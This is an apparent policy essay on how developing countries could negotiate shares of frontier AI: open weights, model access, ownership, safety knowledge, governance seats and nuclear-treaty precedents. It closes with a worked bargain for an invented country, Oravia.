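Gabriel and Kasirzadeh contrast two inventions. In the early 1600s, a London family of surgeons invented forceps for difficult births and kept them secret for more than a century, while mothers and babies elsewhere went on dying. In 1959, Volvo patented the modern seat belt and let every other manufacturer use it for free. The belt has saved perhaps 300,000 lives in the United States alone.

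Supporters of open-weight models point out that a country can run them on its own machines, adapt them to its own languages and keep them even if it quarrels with the supplier. Open models also give closed developers a reason to keep prices down. Building Indian applications on open models is a core part of the Indian government's AI programme. However, someone could use an open model to help design a virus, and a developer can't take back a dangerous model once it is public.

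The lag between open and closed models matters to both sides of this dispute. A short lag makes open models more useful but leaves less time to prepare for what people might do with them. In early 2025, Dennis and colleagues judged that the best open models were fairly close to the best closed ones. The gap could widen if the companies that publish the strongest models stop doing so, as the World Bank fears they will.

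The effect on the race depends on who publishes. If the second-placed developer publishes its model's weights, the leader stays as far ahead as before, but everyone further back can catch up to second place, so the leader has more close rivals. If the leader publishes, it gives up much of its lead. A recipient with little computing power still can't train the next model, so weights alone rarely turn a developing country into a contender. They might save years for a country that already has a large computing programme.

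A government can ask developers to keep publishing open models or ask for a private copy of a closed one. A private copy exposes fewer people to misuse while it stays private. But thieves might steal it from a ministry with weak computer security, and then it would be an open model that nobody had checked for release. Unless the country can protect the files better than most companies, it is probably wiser to ask for good open models that experts have already tested.

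### Use of models

Use of a model is the easiest form of share for a developer to grant, because the model stays on the developer's own computers. The developer can refuse dangerous requests, limit how far customers alter the model and cut off anyone who abuses it. It also gains a customer without adding a new competitor to the race.

For many people the price is the first obstacle. A subscription at $20 a month costs $240 a year, which is about 21 per cent of average income in a country at the upper limit of the World Bank's low-income group ($1,145 per head). Netflix and Microsoft already charge less in poorer countries. AI companies could do the same, but some already run at a loss, and customers in rich countries could pretend to be in poorer ones to get the lower price. Governments that want to promote their own AI companies might pay part of the cost. The American export bank did so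 on a very small scale, with nearly $8 million of financing for AI purchases between January 2020 and September 2023.

Money could in principle buy the same access, and Dennis and colleagues point out that a country can spend cash on whatever it needs most. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue for sharing the technology itself, because donors attach conditions to aid and institutional reforms can take decades. They note that mobile phones improved work, schooling and health in poor countries without depending on either. Both points seem right. A working diagnostic tool may be better than a promise of aid, but a clinic without electricity needs a generator first.

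The main weakness of asking for use of a foreign model is that the provider can withdraw it. Dennis and colleagues describe how the supplier's government could coerce a country that depends on the model by threatening to switch it off unless the country adopts certain policies, such as a ban on a rival's equipment. A government could also restrict a technology that would have spread anyway, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions. The supplier may also withhold the abilities it considers most important to national security, so "access to advanced AI" can mean access to a weaker version.

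Some uses avoid most of these problems. A narrow tool that predicts crop disease or reads X-rays has few military uses, so a supplier has less reason to withhold it. Dennis and colleagues recommend paying for tools like these and better internet connections immediately, while governments debate the rest.

### Money and ownership

A share paid in money doesn't add a competitor in AI development unless the recipient spends it on becoming one. It can also reduce rivalry, as the Windfall Clause is meant to do. But getting anyone to pay is difficult. In 2023, only five of 31 rich donor countries gave more than the UN's target of 0.7 per cent of national income in foreign aid, which is a reason to doubt that they would fund a share from taxes.

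As an alternative to relying on donors' generosity each year, a public fund could buy shares in companies along the AI supply chain and pay the dividends to developing countries. Dennis and colleagues note that the fund would be worth most when AI was disrupting economies most. The fund would therefore work like insurance for a country whose garment factories might close.

Nick Bostrom has proposed what he calls open global investment, in which private companies would develop AGI and people and governments around the world could buy their shares. The proposal adds protection against governments seizing the shares, stronger rules for running the companies, and a state framework for responsible development. Bostrom argues that this is more practical than an international project, especially if time is short, because the companies and stock markets already exist. Critics object that the proposal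 includes no obvious way to deal with a company that uses its AGI to seize power. Governments would have to prevent that through regulation, so shareholders in countries such as Ghana would depend on US officials.

Who owns the shares also affects the race. Suppose an American and a Chinese company are each worth 100 to their own side if they win safely and nothing if they lose. If developing countries own 20 per cent of each, a win is worth 80 to the winner's side and a loss is still worth 0. Both companies then have as much reason to hurry as before, unless they care about the new owners. If each side instead owns 20 per cent of the other's company, a win is still worth 80, but a loss is worth 20. In the two-team race with no information, full enmity and μ = 1, cross-ownership on this scale cuts the risk of disaster from 50 to 33 per cent. Southern ownership may be fairer, but cross-ownership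 would do more for safety. However, neither the American nor the Chinese government seems likely to allow much of it.

The poorest countries have the least money to invest, and one per cent of Anthropic would cost about $14 billion at the listing price. If a country buys new shares, its money also pays for more AI development and may speed up the race. If it buys existing shares from another investor, the company gets nothing directly. A gift of existing shares would be better still for the recipient and wouldn't finance extra computing.

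### Safety knowledge

There is little reason not to share safety knowledge freely with a country that only wants to test models and respond to accidents. But sharing it between competitors can go wrong, as *Safety Not Guaranteed* showed with a model of two states that don't yet fully understand a powerful technology.

One state starts a step ahead in knowledge. In each period, each state chooses to deploy the most powerful version it can, deploy a weaker version it understands better (if it has one), or wait. Waiting lets a state learn, and one that learns enough can eventually deploy the technology with no risk, but its rival may win in the meantime. A disaster is the worst outcome for both.

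Suppose researchers make the most powerful version a little safer and tell both states. If the states keep behaving as before, the risk can only fall. But a state that was waiting because the powerful version was too dangerous may now use it, and its rival may hurry in response. People do something similar when they drive faster because they are wearing a seat belt.

The table illustrates the result with the settings from two of the paper's charts, in which the weaker version causes a disaster 5 per cent of the time and enmity is 0.3 or 0.6. The overall risks were newly calculated from the paper's formulas, on the assumption that the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium available.

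| Risk each time a state deploys its most powerful version | Overall risk, enmity 0.3 | Overall risk, enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.7% | 27% |
| 18% | 9.4% | 19% |
| 16% | 17% | 17% |
| 8% | 8.6% | 8.6% |

At the lower enmity, cutting the risk of the powerful version from 25 to 16 per cent makes a disaster more than four times as likely. At 25 per cent, both states wait. At 18 per cent, the leader deploys the weaker version while the laggard waits. At 16 per cent, both deploy the most powerful version they have. After that point, any further improvement in safety makes a disaster less likely, because neither state can respond by deploying something riskier.

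At the higher enmity, states already deploy their most powerful versions at 25 per cent, so every improvement helps from the start. Oddly, this makes a small safety discovery safer to share between bitter enemies than between moderate rivals. The paper suggests that researchers sometimes wait until an advance is large enough to reduce the overall risk, or work on making a weaker version safer so that states choose it. It doesn't recommend secrecy in general.

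A developing country without a frontier programme has no powerful model to deploy early, so teaching its officials to audit models can't have this effect there. The officials could pass useful discoveries to a competitor, but an auditing course contains few. Research on new training methods needs more care. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists the possible harms of cooperation, which include making AI more capable, revealing sensitive information and giving a partner opportunities to do damage. As an example of the first, Hausenloy and colleagues say that a method that gets the same ability from a smaller, more controllable model might make the largest models far stronger if someone applied it to them.

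A country can also bargain for knowledge. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each side keeps to the pact because it would lose more than it gained by breaking it. When the prize for coming first is large, the pact works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too wide nor too narrow. If a country is far behind, its promise not to race may therefore be worth very little, since nobody expected it to race.

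### A say in the rules

A seat in AI governance requires few resources and creates no new competitor in AI development. Developing countries have little representation now. Of seven major AI agreements made outside the UN between 2019 and 2024, the G7 countries, with 9 per cent of the world's people, were party to all seven, while 118 countries were party to none. Countries outside such groups often follow their rules anyway. For example, many states apply the standards of the Financial Action Task Force, an international anti-money-laundering body, without being full members.

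A say in writing the rules can lower the risk of disaster if those rules restrain the leaders in AI. Ho and colleagues point to aviation, where governments can bar an airline from their airspace if its home country doesn't meet international safety standards. Governments could similarly refuse AI services from countries without certified oversight. A small country that did this alone would mostly hurt itself, but several large ones acting together might persuade a developer to change its practices to avoid losing a market it wanted.

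But large meetings are slow, and AI changes quickly. Ho and colleagues expect that urgent dangers may at first need agreement among a few leading states. A developing country could reasonably accept such a group in an emergency and still object if it became permanent.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh distinguish a claim to material benefit from a right to help govern the technology. Neither is a good substitute for the other, because a country could gain a vote and remain poor, or receive a generous dividend and have no influence over the risks its people face.

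### Courtship and larger markets

A form of share can change how existing competitors behave even if it adds no new one. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) argues that the rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences how AI's benefits spread. Both countries want customers and allies, so a developing country can get better terms while they compete for it. Intelsat's history suggests that such offers can be real and useful but may not outlast the rivalry behind them.

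The bidding could make the rivalry worse. If the United States gives a country chips on condition that it shuts out Chinese models, China loses a market and has more to fear from falling further behind. Dennis and colleagues expect both powers to use sharing this way, for example to win support for export controls. They also mention that a dominant United States might share some benefits with its competitors to reassure them that their basic interests were safe. That would ease the rivalry more directly than sharing with third countries, but it would be much harder to win domestic support for.

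New customers also raise the value of winning. In David Tan's model of two states close to deploying AGI, with a cost of 10 and an even chance that the AI is safe, a state deploys once being first is worth more than 20. Suppose being first is worth 18, so both wait. If a group of developing countries promises the winner an exclusive contract worth 4, being first is worth 22 and both states rush to deploy. If the countries instead promise 60 per cent of the same 4 to the winner and 40 per cent to the runner-up, being first is worth only 18.8 and both still wait.

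### The forms compared

Most countries will want several forms at once, because one is often useless without another. The table lists separately the versions of a demand that affect the race differently.

| Form of share | New competitor near the front? | Effect on rivalry | What the country gains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say in the rules | No | Lowers it if the rules restrain the leaders | Influence over risks and standards | Slow, and brings no income |
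| Use of models | No | Little, unless contracts are exclusive | Better services and productivity soon | The supplier can withdraw it |
| Model weights | Rarely, without much computing power | Can bring followers closer to the leader | Independence and local adaptation | Nobody can recall them |
| Computing power, hosted for others | No, but it strengthens the tenant | Depends on whether the tenant leads | Construction, some jobs, perhaps tax | The tenant decides what it does |
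| Computing power, under national control | Only at very large scale | Little while the pool is small | Research, local models and testing | Needs skilled people and electricity |
| Frontier programme, national | Yes, if it succeeds | Likely to raise it | Skills, and a small chance of leading | Enormous cost for an uncertain result |
| Frontier programme, joint | One at most, and none if it only buys access | Could lower it if the main rivals join | A part in decisions and results | Founders may keep control |
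| Money or ownership | No, unless the money pays for one | Lowers it if competitors value who benefits | Income it can spend on anything | Donors may not pay, and shares are expensive |
| Safety knowledge | No | Little from auditing skills, but small advances can make rivals bolder | Ability to test models and handle accidents | Brings little income by itself |

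## Setting the terms and checking the result

A government that has chosen what to ask for must also decide what to offer in return. The leaders in AI would probably value restraint most, and countries have traded restraint for access to a dangerous technology before.

### The nuclear bargain

In December 1953 US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed at the UN that countries with nuclear technology share its peaceful uses. Under the programme that followed, Atoms for Peace, the United States supplied research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear technology and check that nobody diverted it to weapons.

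The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned the idea into a formal exchange. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any and accept IAEA inspections. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and requires countries to help if they can, with consideration for "the needs of the developing areas of the world". Under Article VI, all parties promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

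Civilian help has contributed to a bomb at least once. India, which never signed the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor from Canada, with heavy water from the United States. Political scientists disagree about whether this was typical.

Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) analysed more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and more likely to succeed, especially if they faced a military threat. The pattern held even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists.

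The following year, Christoph Bluth, Matthew Kroenig, Rensselaer Lee and William Sailor disputed this in the journal *International Security*, and Fuhrmann replied. The critics doubted that ordinary civilian agreements had caused the weapons programmes. In his research, Kroenig attributed the programmes to a narrower kind of help, such as supplying plants that can make bomb material.

An invented example shows why cause is hard to establish here. Suppose 10 of 100 countries secretly want a bomb. All 10 sign civilian agreements, and so do 45 of the other 90. If the 10 later start weapons programmes, 18 per cent of the countries with agreements will have a weapons programme, compared with none of the rest, even though the agreements didn't cause any of the programmes. Researchers can adjust for known threats and rivalries, but a secret wish for a bomb doesn't appear in the data.

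Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) examined the IAEA's aid programme. Countries that received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, meaning the production and handling of reactor fuel, were more likely to pursue weapons. Much of the agency's other aid goes to areas such as cancer treatment and farming. The finding supports Kroenig's view that the kind of help matters, but the same problem arises here, because countries that already secretly wanted weapons may have been more likely to seek help with the fuel cycle.

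Nicholas Miller reached a more reassuring result in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). Between 1954 and 2000, countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons than countries without them. Miller accepts that the programmes provide useful skills, but they also make a secret weapons effort easier to detect, and a country that relies on foreign fuel and equipment has more to lose from sanctions.

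Fuhrmann counted agreements and Miller counted energy programmes, so both could be right. So few countries have sought the bomb that a handful of cases can change the statistics. Even if help greatly increases a country's chance of seeking the bomb, most recipients may never do so. For example, if help tripled the yearly chance from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent, the chance over twenty years would rise from about 4 to 11 per cent.

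A country that rents its computing power is easy to watch and cut off. Miller's explanation implies that this reassures the leaders in AI, but it is also why the country dislikes renting.

The nuclear comparison fails in several places. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and its inspectors can weigh plutonium, but they have no similar way to measure copies of a model. Chips are easier to count, but a limit on computing soon goes out of date. If the computing needed for a given model falls tenfold every two years, a limit of 10²⁴ operations set in 2023 would allow a model in 2027 that would have needed 10²⁶ in 2023. A government also builds a bomb deliberately, whereas it could cause an AI disaster while trying to build something useful. And private companies own most frontier AI, so a promise from Washington might not bind them.

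The gaps in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty are a good guide to drafting. Article IV promises cooperation on peaceful nuclear technology but sets no amounts or dates. The IAEA pays for most of its technical aid from voluntary contributions, and developing countries have spent decades asking for funding that is "sufficient, assured and predictable". The nuclear powers still have their weapons, and when the parties extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, the other countries gave up the chance to let it expire. In 2008 the main suppliers exempted India from their restrictions on nuclear trade, although it had tested weapons and stayed outside the treaty. Countries that had kept their promise not to build weapons could reasonably wonder what they had gained by it. A country that trades away its freedom to build frontier AI should therefore ask for fixed amounts, an end date and a guarantee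 that countries that refuse to sign won't get better terms.

### What developing countries can offer or withhold

Countries that might have built a nuclear bomb could trade on their agreement not to, because others valued it. Few developing countries could build frontier AI, so most need something else to offer.

Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, argue that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could have more influence over catastrophic AI risk than people assume. They make four claims:

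1. Developers might train dangerous models on supercomputers or in data centres in these countries.
2. Developers might depend on people there to rate models' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.
3. Local programmers might turn an open-weight model into a more dangerous one.
4. These countries have often helped to shape international rules, and could do so again.

The first claim still holds, because developers now need enormous amounts of electricity and will look for it in distant countries. But a company that has not yet built anything can threaten to build in a neighbouring country instead. Raymond Vernon, an economist at Harvard, observed in 1971 that a country hosting a mine gains power once the company has put its money into the site. A data centre gives the host less of this power, since the company replaces its expensive chips every few years and could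 install the next ones elsewhere. The host should therefore get its conditions into the first permit.

Rating work gives a country less bargaining power than it did in 2023, because developers now rely heavily on problems that software can mark, such as mathematics and code, and also use models to rate other models. Data gives limited bargaining power too, because a country can't take back text that developers have already used. It can charge for new material, such as recordings of a language with little text online, but developers need such recordings mainly to sell in that country.

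The third claim lets a country offer to investigate people who strip the safeguards from open models, and to tell other governments what it finds. This work becomes more valuable as open models improve, and it also protects the country itself.

Access to their markets gives India, Brazil and Indonesia serious bargaining power, as it does smaller countries that act together. Middle-income countries supplied much of ChatGPT's early traffic, but many of those visitors paid nothing, so losing them would cost OpenAI less than you would expect from the traffic. A government that blocks a popular service also annoys its own citizens. Public contracts are easier to use, because a ministry can choose a supplier that accepts its conditions without banning the others.

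Minerals probably give countries less bargaining power than they seem to. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, and when it suspended exports in 2025, the price rose sharply. But most cobalt goes into batteries and alloys, so an embargo would hurt carmakers long before it slowed an AI company. Countries that export ore also depend on whoever refines it, often China.

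Votes can create institutions against the wishes of a great power, as the 117 votes for the UN's scientific panel did, but they can't make anyone deliver chips. Anna Sytnik argues in *Интеллектуальное большинство*, a column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, that the UN gives 193 states a place to agree on principles but doesn't distribute chips, cloud capacity or rights to models.

Rich countries may have selfish reasons to include poorer ones anyway. Adan wrote *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* for the Centre for the Governance of AI before the 2023 Bletchley summit. The paper first sets out the case for small meetings: they reach agreement faster, most of the danger comes from a few countries, and the rules they set can spread later. A minimum tax on companies, for example, began among rich countries and large economies and grew to include more than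 130 countries.

She answers that AI capabilities spread too. If even one country lets someone publish a tool for designing biological weapons, every country is exposed. Countries that help write rules are also more likely to keep them, and those left out may join a rival group. That last prediction came true when China launched its organisation in July 2026. Her historical evidence is less convincing. She cites two failed agreements, one on investment and one on counterfeit goods, that rich countries negotiated largely among themselves. But France withdrew from the investment talks in 1998, and the European Parliament rejected the counterfeiting agreement in 2012, so opposition inside rich countries was a major reason both failed.

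A country could try to use Adan's first point as a threat by refusing to enforce safety rules unless someone paid. This might work, but it would endanger the country's own people first and make all of its government's later promises less credible.

### Why coalitions form and how they break

In 2001 developing countries won a declaration at the World Trade Organization that patent rules should not prevent governments from protecting public health. African countries, Brazil and India had made a narrow request during a highly visible AIDS epidemic. Abungu, Malonza and Adan use this dispute as an example of how a shared story can change international rules. They also warn that developing countries may decide they can't develop without highly capable AI. Every safety limit would then look like an attack on development, as limits on coal often have. A request for particular tools, such as AI that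 reads X-rays, leaves more room for limits on dangerous systems.

An example with invented numbers shows why countries ask together. Ten countries want a developer to let independent experts test its models. Testing would cost the developer 4.5 in total, whether one country asks or all ten do, and each country's market is worth 1 to it. If only one country threatens to exclude the developer, it will leave that market rather than spend 4.5 to keep it, but it will agree to the testing if all ten make the threat, because it would otherwise lose markets worth 10.

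The developer can also try to split the group. It has to comply as long as five of the ten countries hold firm, so it needs six to drop out. Suppose it offers each of the six a discount worth 0.1. A country that expects the others to hold firm can take the discount and still get the tests, and one that expects the group to collapse might as well take it too. If all six accept, the developer gives up 0.6 to avoid a cost of 4.5. One remedy is a rule that any discount for one member must go to all ten, whether or not they have left, so that no country gains by leaving.

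Something like this happened after the 2001 declaration. The United States wrote stricter patent rules into trade agreements with individual countries, which accepted them in exchange for other things they wanted.

In AI, the side offers come from both the United States and China. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American alliance to secure chip and AI supply chains, in June 2026 and became a founder of China's new organisation in July. Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted a warning that countries in both could lose their place in Pax Silica. The warning is only a draft, but a government with a data centre to finance could well decide not to risk belonging to both.

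Members' interests differ too. Malaysia earns money from the hardware boom, while Zambia struggles to pay for its delegates. The choice of sponsor can also put countries off. According to 72news.ru, Russia's partners on its UN draft were Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. Russia's deputy envoy said the West opposed the draft especially because of its passages on sharing technology, but the objections reported by EconoTimes were mostly about procedure. Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that the draft would prejudge separate UN talks on digital policy. Even Mexico, which voted in favour, asked the sponsors to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the Global Dialogue. A different sponsor with a shorter text might have won over some of the countries that abstained.

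### What is open at the end of 2026

Developing countries can start from *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Finland and Norway launched on 21 September. Its 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission, include William Ruto of Kenya and Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa. It asks companies to test models before release and admit independent evaluators. It also asks governments to report serious incidents to one another, and UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI passes certain thresholds.

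Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared this institution to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). So far, the proposal resembles the inspection half of the nuclear bargain much more than Article IV. It calls for "trusted evaluation" for countries in all regions and says that the gap in access to AI's benefits must not widen, but it includes no request for models, chips or money. Ruto and Ramaphosa are well placed to raise this omission before negotiators settle the remaining terms.

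The call has no legal force and sets no thresholds, and its first signatories did not include the United States, China, Britain or France, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin campaign group, objected that a world agreement would take years while the companies carried on. In the meantime, a developing country can enforce its own laws on computer break-ins.

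France followed with the Paris call on 9 November. Six governments and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed independent evaluation, early warnings and ways to shut systems down. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed. Sierra Leone took part in the meeting, according to Arab48, but Bahrain was the only country from Africa, Asia or Latin America to sign. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or penalties in the French announcement. Still, companies that have publicly promised early warnings will find it awkward to refuse them to Sierra Leone's health ministry.

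China's World AI Cooperation Organization puts more emphasis on technology and training. It had 29 founding members in July and 38 members by mid-August, none of them G7 or EU countries. According to Sytnik, each member has one vote in the council, which decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority. 26 of the 38 members could therefore outvote China. But the headquarters are in Shanghai, and members could still depend on Chinese money and advice because the agreement neither limits how much of the budget one donor may provide nor creates a permanent independent scientific body.

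President Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Split evenly among the other 37 founders, that is about 27 places a year each. At the first summit, in Beijing in November, Iran asked for affordable computing power and models for all countries, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. A new member should look for signs that China has delivered any computing power or models before it gives up another offer. Many founders have yet to ratify the agreement, though Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November, according to Klerk.ru.

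China has also invited the United States to join (UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*). If the United States joined, the organisation could become a place for the two countries to ease their rivalry. The two governments announced a separate AI dialogue in September. Developing countries are not part of it, but they could at least ask the two powers to pass on warnings that concern them.

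The next opportunities at the UN are the December vote on the Russian draft and the second Global Dialogue in May 2027. Developing countries need money for delegates and technical staff before the Dialogue meets. This is a small request that could not plausibly be said to speed up an AI race.

### A demand from an invented country

Oravia has 40 million people and an average income of $4,500. It exports garments and copper, runs call centres and has a large river with room for another dam. It has no frontier AI programme. An American developer wants to build a 200-megawatt data centre there, and a Chinese company has offered cheap models and training.

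Oravia first agrees on common terms with four neighbours, so the developer can't play them off against one another. It then makes its requests in an order that leaves something useful in place if talks break down halfway.

**Notice and testing.** Developers must tell a named office within 72 hours of suspecting that an agent has entered an Oravian system, to avoid a delay like the one in Australia's Medicare case. Oravia also asks to test models in its own languages before public bodies use them, and to publish the results. A team of 12 could do this without the weights, and would cost about half a million dollars a year in salaries, at $40,000 each.

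**Use.** A $20 monthly subscription takes 5.3 per cent of an average Oravian's income. The government offers to buy 200,000 accounts for teachers and nurses at $3 a month, which would cost $7.2 million a year instead of $48 million. The government also asks for twelve months' notice before anyone ends the service, and refuses to make the contract exclusive. Hospitals keep an open-weight model ready on local machines for work that can't stop.

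**Money.** If developers earn $100 million a year in Oravia, a 2 per cent levy raises $2 million, or five cents a person. A claim on future windfalls could be worth far more. If the $488 billion a year in the Windfall Clause example were divided equally among everyone in low-income and developing countries, Oravia would get about $2.9 billion, or 1.6 per cent of its current national income. Oravia therefore accepts a small levy now and concentrates, with its neighbours, on winning a written claim to future profits. It asks American and Chinese developers for the same terms, since a promise from only one side would do less to ease the race between them.

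**Computing power.** If each chip and its cooling use 2 kilowatts, the data centre holds 100,000 chips. Oravia asks for 1 per cent of them, or 1,000, for its universities, hospitals and start-ups. A regional office will see a record of any job that uses more than half of this pool for over two weeks. The developer must also pay for new electricity generation, because the centre would use about 1.75 terawatt-hours a year, more than 4 per cent of Oravia's supply if the country now uses 40 terawatt-hours.

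The other 99,000 chips are the main difficulty. At the speed assumed for a national pool, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month. Oravia might therefore affect the race far more by hosting computing for others than by using AI itself.

The race model of Armstrong and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how the new site could change the risk of disaster. If enmity is complete and all competitors know each other's capability, a leader that is 0.4 ahead runs a 60 per cent risk. Suppose the site adds 0.02 to its owner's capability. The risk rises to 62 per cent if the owner is in second place and falls to 58 per cent if it leads. The 0.02 is a guess. But a country that considers a disaster 100 times as bad as a tenfold rise in income is good could accept at most 1.3 points of added risk, even if it faced ruin, and an increase of two points exceeds that limit.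 Oravia therefore allows the developer to serve customers from the site but requires separate permission for frontier training. It will consider granting this only after independent evaluators have approved the developer's safety plan and Oravia has studied the effect on the race.

In return, Oravia offers the site, a reliable permit and a guaranteed number of paying users. It will keep security flaws confidential for 90 days while developers fix them, report incidents on its own territory and investigate people who remove safeguards from open models. It also promises not to train a frontier model for five years, after which it can reconsider, unlike the countries that signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The promise lapses early if the leading developers stop allowing independent tests. It is worth little from Oravia alone, and somewhat more if a larger neighbour makes it too.

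The developer will probably resist the training condition most. If it threatens to leave, Oravia should give up the data centre and keep negotiating over notice, testing and use. Oravia would lose construction work and some tax, but those three requests don't depend on the data centre.

### What to check after a year

Oravia writes down what would indicate success and failure before it signs, because a minister who has opened a data centre will find it hard to call the centre a mistake.

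| What to check | A sign that the deal is helping | A sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Surprise drills reach the duty officer within 72 hours | The office learns of a breach from the press |
| Testing | A developer fixes a fault that the team found | The developer refuses access to its newest models |
| Use | Clinics with the new tool do better than those still waiting | Most accounts are idle |
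| Money | Payments arrive and go where the budget says | Ministers want to spend them on a frontier programme |
| Oravia's chips | Many groups run modest jobs | One group takes most of the pool for months |
| The developer's chips | They serve customers, as agreed | Frontier training starts without permission |
| Safety testing by the developer | It takes as long as before, or longer | The developer shortens it after gaining the site |
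| The rival power | It still sells to Oravia on ordinary terms | It demands exclusivity, or speeds up a site of its own in reply |

A year without breaches is weak evidence that Oravian systems are secure. If agents entered them once a year on average, there would still be a 37 per cent chance of a year with no breaches, so the government needs to run drills. It can learn more about the tools by choosing at random who gets them first. If 200 of 400 clinics are randomly chosen to get a diagnostic model now and the rest get it next year, any clear difference between the two groups before then is probably due to the model.

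The effect on the race is much harder to measure. A developer may shorten its testing because a rival released something, rather than because of the Oravian site. The government can compare that developer with others that gained no new site, but with only a few companies the comparison is weak evidence. A frontier training run in the building would be better, more direct evidence, as would a rival naming the Oravian site when it announces its own.

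Inspectors can check part of this from the electricity meter. A large training run tends to keep thousands of chips busy day and night, while customer demand rises and falls. A company could disguise the pattern, so the permit also lets inspectors see the records of large jobs.

For each warning sign, Oravia needs a response it can carry out without hurting its own people. If notices come late, the developer pays a penalty. If frontier training starts without permission, Oravia freezes the site's expansion and tells the other governments in its group. It doesn't punish the developer by cutting off the hospitals' accounts, because patients would suffer first. The national audit office, which had no part in the negotiations, publishes the results, including how many of the 1,000 chips were used.
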